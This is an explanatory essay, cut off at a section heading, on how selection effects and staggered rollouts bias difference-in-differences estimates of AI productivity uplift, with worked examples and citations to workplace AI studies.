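# Selection effects in staggered adoption studies of AI uplift

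## What a staggered adoption study measures

A staggered adoption study estimates the effect of a new tool, law or programme by using differences in when people or organisations adopt it. The researcher follows those who have adopted it and those who have not, and compares how outcomes change in the two groups. Economists have used the design to study minimum wages and the expansion of public health insurance in American states. The design is based on a method called difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that estimates causal effects without a randomised trial.

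Much of the field evidence on AI at work comes from firms that hand out an AI tool over the course of a year and see output rise. A staggered adoption study is meant to measure how much of that rise is uplift, the change in a person's or organisation's output, speed or quality that comes from using AI. The raw rise can be a poor measure of uplift. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and companies often count them as a rough measure of a developer's output. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The main estimate of the gain associated with AI use is a factor of 1.46. The rest of the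 rise happened over time among users and non-users alike.

### The comparison nobody observes

If a developer starts using an AI tool in January, the tool's effect on her March output is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her output that month with the tool and Y(0) is what it would have been without it. The effect on adopters is the average of this difference over everyone who adopted the tool. The hard part is estimating Y(0), because it can't be observed for someone who is using the tool.

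Comparing adopters with their own past credits the tool with everything else that changed in the meantime, such as a busy season or a new target. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same month credits the tool with every difference between the two sorts of people. Difference-in-differences takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

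τ = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the adopters' average output before and after they start, C₁ and C₂ are the comparison group's averages in the same two periods, and τ (tau) is the estimated effect on adopters.

The formula gives the right answer only if, without AI, the adopters' output would have changed by as much as the comparison group's did. This is the parallel trends assumption, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains how the formula follows from it. Under the assumption, the adopters' second-period output without AI would have been A₁ + (C₂ − C₁), their own starting point plus the comparison group's change. Subtracting that from A₂ gives the formula. Nobody observes the adopters without AI in the second period, so researchers can make the assumption more or less believable but can't confirm it directly with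 data.

Parallel trends allows adopters to differ from everyone else, as long as the gap would have stayed the same size without the tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more prolific before they used the tools. The subtraction removes such a gap if it is fixed, because it is there in both periods. It does not remove a difference in how output would have changed anyway. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show that the assumption is safe only when that change is unrelated, on average, to whatever led people to adopt.

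Two further conditions get less attention. First, the tool must have no effect before it arrives. If a developer saves up routine fixes until her licence comes through, her A₁ is artificially low and the estimate will be too high. Second, one person's use must not alter another person's output. This is plausible for the remote customer-service staff in a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, who work independently of one another, but less so for programmers who review each other's code. If non-adopters spend time checking the extra code that adopters produce, C₂ falls and the estimate is again too high.

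The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group has in place of the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year when the experiment began, and workers in both groups may have used it. The result is therefore the effect of adding Copilot to whatever people already had, which may well be smaller than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

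### From four averages to a regression

With thousands of people and dozens of months, researchers usually let a regression do the subtracting. The standard one is the two-way fixed effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the output of person i in month t. αᵢ is a separate intercept for each person, which absorbs everything stable about them, such as skill or seniority. φₜ is a separate intercept for each month, which absorbs whatever affected everyone at once, such as holidays or a company-wide target. Dᵢₜ equals 1 in months when person i has adopted and 0 otherwise, εᵢₜ is the error term, and β is the estimated effect. Roth and colleagues show that β equals the τ of the simple formula when there are two periods and a single adoption date. With many adoption dates, β and τ can differ because the regression also uses people who already have the tool as a comparison group for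 later starters.

A single β compresses the whole period after adoption into one number. An event study gives one number per month, counted from each person's own start:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + Σᵣ βᵣ · 1[Rᵢₜ = r] + εᵢₜ

Rᵢₜ is the number of months since person i adopted, negative before adoption. 1[Rᵢₜ = r] equals 1 when that number is r and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out r = −1, the month before adoption, so every βᵣ is a difference from that month. The coefficients before adoption should be near zero if adopters and the comparison group were following the same trend. The coefficients after adoption show how the gain changes over time. In the event study by He and colleagues, the gain was a factor of 1.32 at three months, 1.27 at six and 1.41 at nine, so most of it came within the first three months.

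### Levels and logs

In an invented example, adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 26, while non-adopters go from 15 to 18 over the same period.

| | Before | After | Change | Change in natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 20 | 26 | 6 | 0.262 |
| Non-adopters | 15 | 18 | 3 | 0.182 |
| Difference | | | 3 | 0.080 |

In levels, the effect is 3 pull requests a month. Without the tool, adopters would have gained 3 like everyone else and reached 23, so the tool raised their output by 3/23, or 13 per cent. In logs, the effect is 0.080 log points. A log-point estimate b multiplies output by eᵇ, which here gives 1.083, or about 8 per cent. (For small numbers log points and percentages nearly agree, and 0.10 is about 10.5 per cent. For large ones they do not: 0.54 log points is a rise of 72 per cent.)

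The same four numbers give two answers because each scale implies a different figure for what adopters would have produced without the tool. Parallel trends in levels means adopters would have added the same number of pull requests as non-adopters, reaching 23. Parallel trends in logs means they would have grown by the same proportion, 20 per cent, reaching 24. These cannot both be true, so parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on the other. The two figures would match if the groups had started at the same level or if non-adopters' output had not changed. They differ most when adopters start far ahead and everyone's output is changing fast, which can easily be the case for early adopters of AI tools.

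The choice between logs and levels should depend on how the background change would have affected the adopters. Logs suit a proportional change, such as a faster testing system that lets everyone finish a fifth more work. If the change adds the same number to everyone's output, as a new rule that every engineer must file three compliance changes a month would, levels are the better choice. Often several things changed at once and neither scale is obviously right, in which case a reader should want to see both estimates.

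Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed when the choice of scale does not matter. Parallel trends holds on every scale essentially only if adoption was as good as random, the distribution of outcomes without the tool was stable over time in each group, or the population divides into one part that meets the first condition and another that meets the second. They also propose a check, which adds the comparison group's change in the share of people at each level of output to the adopters' share at that level before adoption. If any result is negative, parallel trends must fail on at least one scale. For example, if 4 per cent of adopters used to write fewer than five pull requests a month, and the share of non-adopters below five fell by 10 percentage points, the implied share of adopters below five without the tool would be minus 6 per cent,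 which is impossible. Passing the check proves much less, because a sample may be too small to expose the problem.

A regression in logs averages each person's proportional change, so a developer who goes from 1 pull request to 2 counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 40. This works well for studying the typical worker but poorly for studying the firm's total output. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, so months in which a person produced nothing drop out of the data. He and colleagues ran a second model that keeps those months and still found the jump at adoption.

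### Access, first use and amount of use

The switch Dᵢₜ turns on at the date of adoption, but studies define adoption differently. It may be the day a worker gets access to the tool or the day she first uses it. Other studies use the word to mean how much she uses the tool, which has no single date.

In the Copilot experiment, Dillon and colleagues tracked 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and gave a random half of them access to the tool. Over 90 per cent of those with access used it at least once within six months, but the average worker with access used it in 41 per cent of weeks, and fewer than 2 per cent used it every week. The average ranged from 6.3 per cent of weeks at the least active firm to 75 per cent at the most active. Defining adoption as first use therefore counts nearly everyone with access as an adopter, while requiring use in at least half the weeks excludes a large part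 of the same group.

Customer-support studies tend to date adoption from when agents get access to a tool. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the staggered introduction of an assistant that suggests replies during customer chats. It found, in data on 5,172 agents, that access raised issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Agents could ignore or edit the suggestions, so this average includes both those who relied on the tool and those who barely used it.

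Studies of programmers more often have logs of actual use. He et al. date adoption by the first month in which the logs show a developer using either of two coding tools. Even with logs, the definition differs slightly between the paper's analyses. The event study counts months from first use, while the main regression sets the switch back to 0 in any later month without recorded use. If a developer first uses one of the tools in May and uses neither in June, the event study treats them as an adopter in June, while the main regression treats them as a non-user.

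Amount of use looks like the most informative measure but is the hardest to interpret. In the same company, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their pull requests, while light users gained nothing. He et al. treat this result as descriptive because the causation may run either way, since a developer with a lot to ship will also use the tool a lot.

### The effect on whom

An estimate is always an average over some set of people, and three averages are in common use.

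| Effect | Whom it averages over | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on adopters | People who took up the tool | What has the tool done for those who use it? |
| Effect on everyone | The whole population, as if all used the tool | What would happen if use became universal? |
| Intention-to-treat effect | Everyone with access, users and non-users together | What does a firm gain by handing out access? |

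Suppose a firm gives all 100 of its developers a licence for an AI tool. Forty use it, and each gains 3 pull requests a month. The other sixty don't use it, but would gain 1 each if they did. The average effect on adopters is 3. The average effect if everyone used the tool would be 1.8, or (40 × 3 + 60 × 1) / 100. The intention-to-treat effect is 1.2, because the sixty non-users gain nothing. All three figures are correct, but a forecaster who multiplies the first by the size of the workforce will overstate the total gain by two thirds, even if every developer eventually uses the tool.

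Difference-in-differences estimates the effect on adopters, and the adoption date a study uses determines who counts as an adopter. If that date is when people got access, the result is an intention-to-treat effect for those people, who may be a hand-picked part of the firm. Estimating the effect on everyone also requires knowing how the tool would work for people who have not taken it up, because benefits vary between people. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Alibaba trial, in which the company gave a random set of customer-service agents access to an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customer ratings rose for agents whose ratings had been poor and fell for the top fifth. A rollout that started with the weaker agents would have suggested a larger gain in ratings than the whole workforce could expect.

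When access is random and use is voluntary, a study can also estimate the effect on people who became users because they were given access. Economists call this the local average treatment effect, and both Ni and colleagues and Dillon and colleagues report it beside the intention-to-treat effect. In the Copilot experiment, access cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, averaged over everyone who received a licence. For people who became regular users because of the licence, using Copilot in at least half the weeks, the cut was 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent of the 11.7 hours that the average worker had previously spent on email. The second figure is essentially the first divided by the increase in the share of regular users that the licences caused, which must have been about 36 percentage points. This calculation assumes that a licence has no effect on people who do not become regular users.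 If occasional users also save some time, 3.6 hours is too high because it includes their savings.

### Why rollouts are so often staggered

Firms rarely give everyone an AI tool on the same day, partly because training and licences are limited. The firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied could train only so many agents at a time, had a limited budget, and wanted to avoid disrupting its service. Copilot was scarce when it first came out, and Dillon and colleagues report that each firm could buy at most 300 licences, enough for only a small fraction of its office staff.

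Long trials with a clean comparison group are rare because it is hard to withhold a tool that people want. In the Copilot experiment, some workers in the control group got licences anyway. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that most, but not all, of its 56 firms kept to the random allocation for the full six months. The company with the doubling target paid for coding tools without a cap on seats, and start dates varied because developers adopted the tools at their own pace.

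A shortage of licences can help researchers, because a firm can then allot them by lottery. The firms in the Copilot experiment agreed to allot at least 50 licences this way. Without a lottery, a manager decides who goes first, or the most eager people sign up.

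## Finding out who adopted and why

The reasons people adopted when they did determine whether difference-in-differences can correct for the differences between adopters and everyone else. Researchers can rarely identify those reasons from output data alone.

### When self-selection is harmless

Ghanem and colleagues work out exactly when parallel trends survives self-selection. Let ω (omega) stand for everything that adoption depended on, apart from pure chance. For a developer, ω might include her skill, how last month went and what she expects from the tool. Let ΔY(0) be the change in her output between the two periods if she never got the tool. Parallel trends holds for every way of deciding on the basis of ω if and only if

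E[ΔY(0) ∣ ω] = E[ΔY(0)]

The left side is the average change among people with the same ω, and the right side is the average change among everyone. So knowing what people based their decision on must not help predict how their output would have changed without the tool. In a staggered rollout, this must hold for the change from each period to the next.

The condition covers "every way of deciding" because researchers often know what information decision-makers looked at but not how they weighed it. A manager may have studied last quarter's figures and then favoured the strongest people, or the weakest. If the condition fails, at least one rule based on that information breaks parallel trends. Parallel trends might still hold under another rule because two errors happen to cancel, but that isn't a safe assumption.

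If a researcher assumes nothing about why people adopted, ω could include anything, even next month's luck, and the condition holds only if everyone's output would have changed by exactly the same amount. Ghanem and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" result. The comparison group's data can show that output did not change equally, and for monthly pull requests they surely would, since one developer goes on leave while another finishes a project. Any believable study of this kind therefore relies on some assumption about why people adopted, even if the paper never states it.

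To see what different reasons for adopting require, we can write a person's output without the tool as Yₜ(0) = α + φₜ + εₜ. As before, α is fixed for each person and φₜ is shared by everyone, while εₜ is the person's own variation over time. In the last row of the table, g is a person's gain from the tool and k is the cost of adopting it.

| Adoption depends on | Parallel trends requires | In words |
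|---|---|---|
| Anything, including the future | ε₂ = ε₁ for everyone | Nobody has ups and downs of their own |
| Fixed traits | E[ε₂ ∣ α] = E[ε₁ ∣ α] | Strong and weak performers would have changed equally |
| Fixed traits and past shocks | E[ε₂ ∣ α, ε₁] = ε₁ | On average, a bad month never wears off |
| Gains and costs | E[ε₂ ∣ g, k] = E[ε₁ ∣ g, k] | People with more to gain would have changed as much as the rest |

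The requirement for past shocks is much harder to meet than the one for fixed traits. Output has to follow a random walk, in which a fall this month lowers expected output by the full amount in every later month. Some changes have that lasting effect, such as a permanent move to part-time work, but a week of illness lowers output only temporarily.

### Four cases with a true effect of 10 per cent

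In each of these invented cases, the tool raises adopters' output by 10 per cent. The comparison group goes from 20 pull requests a month to 21 for reasons unrelated to AI, and the researcher analyses the logarithm of output.

| Case | Extra change adopters would have had without the tool | Estimated effect | What a chart of the months before adoption shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Adopters are always 50 per cent more productive | None | 10% | A steady gap |
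| (b) Adopters were already growing 1 per cent a month faster | +7.2% | 17.9% | A widening gap |
| (c) Adopters sign up after a month 10 per cent below normal | +11.1% | 22.2% | A dip just before adoption |
| (d) Adopters change role in the month they adopt, which adds 8 per cent | +8% | 18.8% | Nothing unusual |

**(a) A fixed advantage.** Adopters go from 30 pull requests to 34.65. Without the tool they would have grown by 5 per cent, like everyone else, to 31.5, and the tool adds 10 per cent to that. Comparing changes in logs removes their initial 50 per cent lead because that lead is constant in logs. In levels, the estimate would be 3.65 pull requests, while the true effect is 3.15.

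**(b) Selection on trends.** Over the seven months from the month before adoption to the sixth month after it, an extra 1 per cent of growth a month compounds to 7.2 per cent (1.01⁷ = 1.072). This adds 0.07 log points, or about 7 percentage points, to the estimate, which becomes 17.9 per cent rather than 17 because the two increases multiply. This could easily happen if junior developers, who are improving quickly anyway, are also the quickest to try new tools. The error grows with the length of the study. By the twelfth month after adoption the estimate would be 25 per cent, and the rising estimates would look just like users getting better with practice.

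**(c) Selection on temporary shocks.** Adopters normally produce 30 pull requests a month, but only 27 in the month before they sign up. Their return to 30 is counted as the tool's effect, an 11 per cent rise, even though the same rise would have appeared with a useless tool. This is regression to the mean, in which the month after an unusually bad one is likely to be better.

Labour economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who found in 1978 that people entering American job training programmes had typically seen their earnings fall shortly before. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (Marx, Tamer and Tang, 2023) quotes his explanation that the Department of Labor had instructions to enrol unemployed workers. *Matching ≤ Hybrid ≤ Difference in Differences* (2024) points out that trainees also had permanently lower earnings than other people. Difference-in-differences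 removes this permanent gap but leaves the temporary one in the estimate. A study of a customer-support centre would have the same problem if the centre gave its first AI licences to agents whose performance had just dropped.

The comparison group can make this worse. If people join after bad months, those who stay out will on average have just had slightly better months than usual, and their output will tend to fall. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the adopters' recovery and the non-adopters' decline both push the estimate up. It also shows why matching adopters to non-adopters with the same output last month may not fix the problem. Suppose two developers each merged 27 pull requests last month. One normally merges 30 and signs up because her output has slipped, while the other normally merges 27 and sees no reason to sign up.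 They match on last month's output, but the first will soon be merging 3 more a month than the second without any help from AI.

Researchers need to know whether a change in output before adoption is a lasting trend or a passing shock, because correcting for one can worsen the bias from the other. *Complements or Substitutes?* (2026), a study of automated insulin delivery, discusses this problem for a common correction, which extends the trend from before adoption into the later months. The correction works if the trend would have continued. But if adopters' output has only dipped temporarily, the extended line keeps falling when output was about to recover, so the corrected estimate is even further above the truth than the uncorrected one. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) notes that a dip may also partly reflect people changing their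 behaviour because they know the programme is coming.

The estimate can also be too low, because someone who starts using AI in a month when they have an exceptional amount to ship will probably produce less afterwards, whatever the tool does.

**(d) A change in the same month.** Suppose developers move from maintaining old code to building a new product and start using the tool in the same month. If their output had matched the comparison group's exactly until then, a chart of the earlier months can't reveal the problem. The same problem arises with a burst of motivation or a new way of working. He and colleagues raise this possibility for their own company, where the most eager developers may have adopted AI and begun splitting their pull requests, or working longer, in the same month. They accept that checking the months before adoption can't rule this out, so they looked at working time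 directly. Extra working days accounted for at most about a third of the jump at adoption.

Whether to subtract such a change depends on its cause. If the tool led developers to take on more work, the added output is part of uplift, and He and colleagues count it that way. If a new team leader got people to use AI and also to work longer hours, the effect of the longer hours isn't part of uplift and should be subtracted.

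### How far off an estimate can be

For any choice of ω, Ghanem and colleagues split the error into two parts:

estimate − true effect on adopters = Δ_sel + Δ_dev

Δ_dev is the error that arises because people with different ω would have changed by different amounts. Δ_sel is the error that arises because adoption also depended on things outside ω. The paper takes ω to cover everything up to the moment of adoption, meaning fixed traits and past shocks. If a share ρ (rho) of any gap in output persists into the second period, then

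Δ_dev = (ρ − 1)(A₁ − C₁)

where A₁ − C₁ is the gap in average output before adoption. Δ_sel is then the difference between the groups in the part of later output, without the tool, that nobody could have predicted from the past. It is zero if people had no special knowledge of what was coming. It is positive if, say, developers took up the tool because they knew that a large project was about to start.

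When ρ is 1, the gap before adoption doesn't bias the estimate, however large it is. When ρ is below 1, adopters who start behind would have caught up anyway, which makes the estimate too high, and adopters who start ahead would have fallen back, which makes it too low. In the study by He and colleagues, early adopters led by nearly two standard deviations. If a tenth of that lead would have disappeared anyway, the estimate for them is too low by almost 0.2 standard deviations. This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies the same rate of fading to every gap, and a lead that comes from skill will probably last longer than one that comes from a good month.

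Ghanem and colleagues test the formula on an American job training programme, using a randomised trial as the benchmark. They compare 185 trainees with 15,992 people from outside the trial. Difference-in-differences puts the gain in 1978 earnings at $3,621, which is $1,827 more than the trial's estimate of $1,794. In 1975 the trainees had earned $12,119 less than the comparison group. Two ways of estimating ρ give 0.60 and 0.70. With that earnings gap, these values imply a Δ_dev of roughly $4,800 or $3,700, far above the actual error. But the trainees' 1975 earnings were also $2,049 lower, relative to the comparison group's, than their 1974 earnings predicted. If the same shortfall recurred after the training, the implied error drops to about $2,800 or $1,600, on either side of the actual error.

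Adjusting for age, education, marital status and ethnicity halved the gap in 1975 earnings and cut the actual error to $642. The usual check of earlier trends had not revealed this error, because the two groups' earnings changed by similar amounts between 1974 and 1975. In an AI study, a large gap in output before adoption is therefore a reason for caution even when the two groups' earlier trends are parallel.

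### Selection on gains

People also adopt a tool because they expect it to help them more than it would help others. Suppose 30 per cent of a workforce adopts and gains 20 per cent, while the remaining 70 per cent would gain 5 per cent. The average effect is 20 per cent among adopters, but it would be 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5, or 9.5 per cent, if everyone adopted.

A good difference-in-differences study of this firm would correctly report 20 per cent, but a forecaster who applied that to the whole workforce would more than double the true figure. Most of the benefit has already arrived, because the 30 per cent who use the tool contribute 6 of the 9.5 points. (These are averages per person. If the adopters also started out 50 per cent more productive, universal use would raise the firm's total output by 10.9 per cent, because the larger gain would apply to a larger share of the work.)

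Selection on gains biases the estimate for adopters only if people with more to gain would also have changed differently without the tool. This is unlikely when the gain comes from something stable, such as writing in a programming language that the model handles well, but quite likely when the gain depends on the work at hand. For example, a developer who has just taken on many small, repetitive fixes has a good reason to start using AI that month, and would have merged more pull requests anyway. The study would then overstate the effect even for adopters.

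Marx and colleagues analyse an extreme version, in which people know in each period how they would do with and without the programme and pick the better option. In their model, where outcomes are either success or failure, parallel trends holds only under very restrictive conditions. One such condition is that nobody does strictly better with the programme in one period and strictly better without it in the other. That would rule out much ordinary use of AI tools, which people use for one task and not for the next.

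### Trying a tool and dropping it

Many people try an AI tool, find out whether it helps, and then keep it or drop it. In Marx and colleagues' model of this behavior, people choose based on what they already know, see how the first period goes, and choose again. Whether the parallel trends assumption holds depends on what they learn.

The parallel trends assumption still holds if people learn only how well the tool works for them. Some people drop the tool after a disappointing month, but they learn nothing from that month about how their output would have changed without it. Without the tool, the output of those who keep it and those who drop it would therefore have changed in the same way, assuming that what people knew at the start was also unrelated to that change. Trying a tool out of curiosity is compatible with parallel trends for similar reasons, since the person wants to learn something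 and has not yet seen the results.

The parallel trends assumption typically fails if people learn how well they work without the tool and use that to decide whether to adopt it. A developer who has had a poor few months may conclude that her old methods no longer suit her work, and so adopt AI. Adoption then depends on past output, even though no manager selected people with low output, and the estimated uplift includes any recovery that would have happened without AI.

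The harmless kind of learning seems fairly common with AI tools, since developers do give up on assistants that keep suggesting bad code. But people also stop using a tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. This matters when a study counts months without recorded use as months without AI, as the main regression by He and colleagues does. A developer who spends October in planning meetings doesn't use the tool or merge much code, so the study counts her October as a low-output month without AI, which makes the months with AI look better. Counting every month from first use onward as a month with AI avoids this problem.

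Dropping out also changes whom the average describes. If half of those who try a tool gain 20 per cent and keep it, while the other half gain nothing and stop, a study of continuing users will find a gain of 20 per cent, but the expected gain for someone about to try the tool is 10 per cent.

### Questions to ask of a rollout

A reader should first find out whether the workers, their managers or the head of the firm chose to adopt the tool, since each had different reasons and knew different things. Often some people volunteer and others receive the tool because their figures were poor. Asking those who made the decision why they made it can help. Ghanem and colleagues cite a survey of American governors about whether to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in which the reasons ranged from state finances to residents' health. A firm could ask its team leaders a similar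 question in an afternoon.

The next step is to establish what the decision-makers knew and when. The date of the decision can matter more than the date of first use. If a developer asked for a licence after a bad March and received it in June, her output had probably recovered by May, so a comparison that starts in May is fairly safe. If she could switch the tool on the same day, the comparison starts from the bad month. It also helps to know whether the decision-makers could anticipate upcoming work, for example because they assigned next quarter's projects.

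The last thing to find out is what else changed in the month a developer started using AI. A change that affected everyone equally doesn't bias the comparison. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues argue that developers who did not use AI faced the same target and pressure as those who did. But the announcement of the target also set off a wave of adoption, and a shared target can't explain why one developer started in July and another in November. To explain that, a reader needs to know whether new roles, new managers, training days or project deadlines fell in the same months as people's first use of the tool.

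## Choosing whom to compare adopters with

The standard two-way fixed effects regression can give a wrong answer even when parallel trends holds exactly, because when adoption dates are staggered, it partly compares new adopters with people who already have the tool. If the tool's effect on those existing users is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth from the new adopters' gain.

### A three-period example

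Suppose two equally large teams each produce 10 units per person in every period without AI. The tool adds 2 units in the first period of use and 4 in the second. The early team adopts it in period 2 and the late team in period 3, when the data end.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Late team | 10 | 10 | 12 |

In the three cells of the table where a team is using the tool, the effects are 2, 4 and 2. Their mean is 2.67, but the regression estimate is 1.

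The reason lies in how the regression weights the cells. Let D be 1 when a team has the tool and 0 otherwise. The weight on each cell is proportional to the part of D that the team and period intercepts leave unexplained:

residual = D − team's average D − period's average D + overall average D

The early team has the tool in 2/3 of the periods and the late team in 1/3. The share of teams with the tool is 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three periods, and 1/2 overall. Each weight is a residual divided by the sum of the three residuals, which is 1/3.

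| Cell | Residual | Weight | True effect | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early team, period 2 | 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3 | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Early team, period 3 | 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6 | −0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| Late team, period 3 | 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6 | +0.5 | 2 | +1 |
| Total | 1/3 | 1 | | 1 |

The regression gives the largest effect in the data a negative weight. This design and its weights come from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*. In their example, the effect is 1 in the first period of use and 4 in the second, but the regression returns −0.5, so a tool that helps everyone in every period appears to do harm.

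Averaging two difference-in-differences comparisons gives the same answer. Between periods 1 and 2, the early team gains 2 and the late team gains nothing, so the first comparison correctly gives 2. Between periods 2 and 3, the late team gains 2 by adopting the tool, but the early team also gains 2 because the tool's effect on it grows from 2 to 4. The second comparison therefore gives 0, and the average of the two is 1.

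The direction of the error depends on how the effect changes with use. If the effect stayed at 2, the regression would correctly return 2. If it faded from 2 to 1 as the novelty wore off, the regression would return 2.5, which is larger than the effect on any adopter at any point.

### Where the negative weights fall

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the same thing happens with any number of groups and dates. As *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) summarises his result, the regression estimate is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period comparison the data allow. The weights are all positive, and they are larger for bigger groups and for groups that adopt near the middle of the study. But some comparisons use people who already have the tool as the comparison group, which subtracts any growth in the tool's effect on them.

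De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille go from comparisons to effects. Under parallel trends, they show, the expected coefficient is

β = Σ ω(g,t) × Δ(g,t)

where Δ(g,t) is the average effect on group g in period t, the sum runs over every cell with the tool, and the weights ω add up to 1 but can be negative. A cell's weight tends to be lower when more groups have the tool in that period and when its own group has had the tool for longer. Negative weights therefore fall mainly on the earliest adopters in the last months of a study. In an AI rollout that ends with nearly everyone using the tool, those are the most experienced users.

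The paper also offers a check on how much this could matter. The researcher rescales the weights so that they average 1 and divides the size of the coefficient by their standard deviation. The result is the smallest standard deviation of true effects across cells at which the average effect could be zero. In the example, the rescaled weights are 3, −1.5 and 1.5, their standard deviation is 1.87, and the ratio is 1/1.87, or 0.53. The true effects have a standard deviation of 0.94, which is above 0.53, so the coefficient alone could not establish that the tool helped.

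Never-adopters reduce the problem. If a third team of the same size never gets the tool, the weights on the three cells become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the regression returns 2. No weight is negative any more, but the early team's second period has a weight of zero, so the estimate remains below 2.67.

Negative weights occur in real data. In a study of countries that abolished primary school fees, *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) found them on about 26 per cent of the country-years after abolition. It suggests dropping the last years of data, or keeping only a fixed number of years after each country's reform. Either can remove the negative weights, but the remaining weights may still be far from equal.

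### Event studies can mix up the months

The usual event-study regression, which gives each month before or after adoption its own coefficient, can have a similar fault. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham showed that if the effect follows a different path in different cohorts (groups of people who adopt at the same date), the coefficient for one month also picks up effects from other months.

AI tools can easily produce such differences, since people who start later often start with a better model. Take the early team, the late team and the team that never adopts, and suppose that the late team gains 4 in its first period instead of 2. Nothing else changes. The event-study regression then gives these results:

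| Time relative to adoption | True average effect | Event-study estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods before first use | 0 | −0.8 |
| First period of use | 3 | 3 |
| Second period of use | 4 | 4.2 |

Only the early team reaches a second period of use, and its effect in that period is 4. The estimate adds a tenth of the late team's first-period effect and subtracts a tenth of the early team's first-period effect, giving 4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 4.2.

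The −0.8 matters more because it makes adopters' output appear to have been rising before adoption, when every team's output was flat. With other numbers, the same mixing could hide a real trend. If the cohorts gained different amounts, a flat line before adoption in an ordinary event study is therefore weaker evidence that there was no earlier trend than it looks.

### Three methods that avoid existing users

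Economists have developed several staggered-robust estimators, which never use people who already have the tool as the comparison group. Three are in common use.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, break the problem into small pieces. They take one cohort at a time, say the people who start in month g, and estimate its effect in each later month t:

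effect(g,t) = average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) in cohort g − average of (Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎) in the comparison group

This is the simple formula with four averages again. It always starts from the last month before the cohort adopted, and it compares the cohort with people who still lack the tool in month t. If the cohort contains more senior people than the comparison group, the method can give senior people in the comparison group more weight. The researcher averages the effects only at the end, with weights that she chooses and can report. With the team that never adopts, the effects in the original example are 2 and 4 for the early team and 2 for the late team. Their plain average is 2.67, the correct answer.

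Sun and Abraham keep the event-study regression but give every cohort its own coefficient for each month before and after adoption. For each of these months, they average the coefficients across cohorts, weighting each cohort by its size. The comparison group is the never-adopters or, if there are none, the last cohort to adopt. With never-adopters as the comparison group and no adjustment for personal characteristics, each cohort's coefficient equals the estimate from Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula.

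Kirill Borusyak, Xavier Jaravel and Jann Spiess instead predict what each adopter would have produced without the tool, a method known as imputation. They estimate the person and month intercepts using only observations without the tool, which are adopters' months before adoption and all of the never-adopters' months. The predicted output without AI is the person's intercept plus the month's intercept. The effect is actual output minus this prediction, averaged over all the months with the tool. In the example, every observation without the tool is 10, so the prediction is always 10 and the method also recovers 2, 4 and 2.

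Imputation uses all the months before adoption, while the other two methods use only the last one. This usually makes its estimates more precise, but the method requires parallel trends to hold throughout those earlier months.

### How much the choice of method changes results

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses with staggered adoption dates from 116 economics papers. Switching from the standard regression to a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's changed the estimate's sign in about 15 per cent of comparisons, and switching to imputation changed it in 12 per cent. Some of these comparisons cover periods before adoption, where the true value should be near zero and noise can easily flip the sign. Excluding them lowers the figures to 12.3 and 8.2 per cent.

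Negative weights were usually small. In the typical analysis that produced a single estimate, they fell on about 8 per cent of post-adoption observations and made up 1.4 per cent of the total absolute weight. Allowing for noise, Hull estimates a 2.4 per cent probability that the standard regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign when judged against Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach, and 0.7 per cent when judged against imputation.

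The newer methods are less precise than the regression. Standard errors were on average 40 per cent larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and 9 per cent larger with imputation. To match the regression's precision, a study would need roughly twice as many people with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and a fifth more with imputation.

This is reassuring for older studies of laws and public programmes, but less so for AI. In the same data, the sign changed more often where more of the sample was treated from the start, and less often where more of it was never treated. Company rollouts of AI tools often have many existing users and few people who never start. Forecasters also need the size of the effect, which can vary a lot between estimators. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues got 0.201 log points from the standard regression with calendar-month intercepts,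 and 0.132 and 0.162 from two staggered-robust estimators.

### None of these methods corrects for selection

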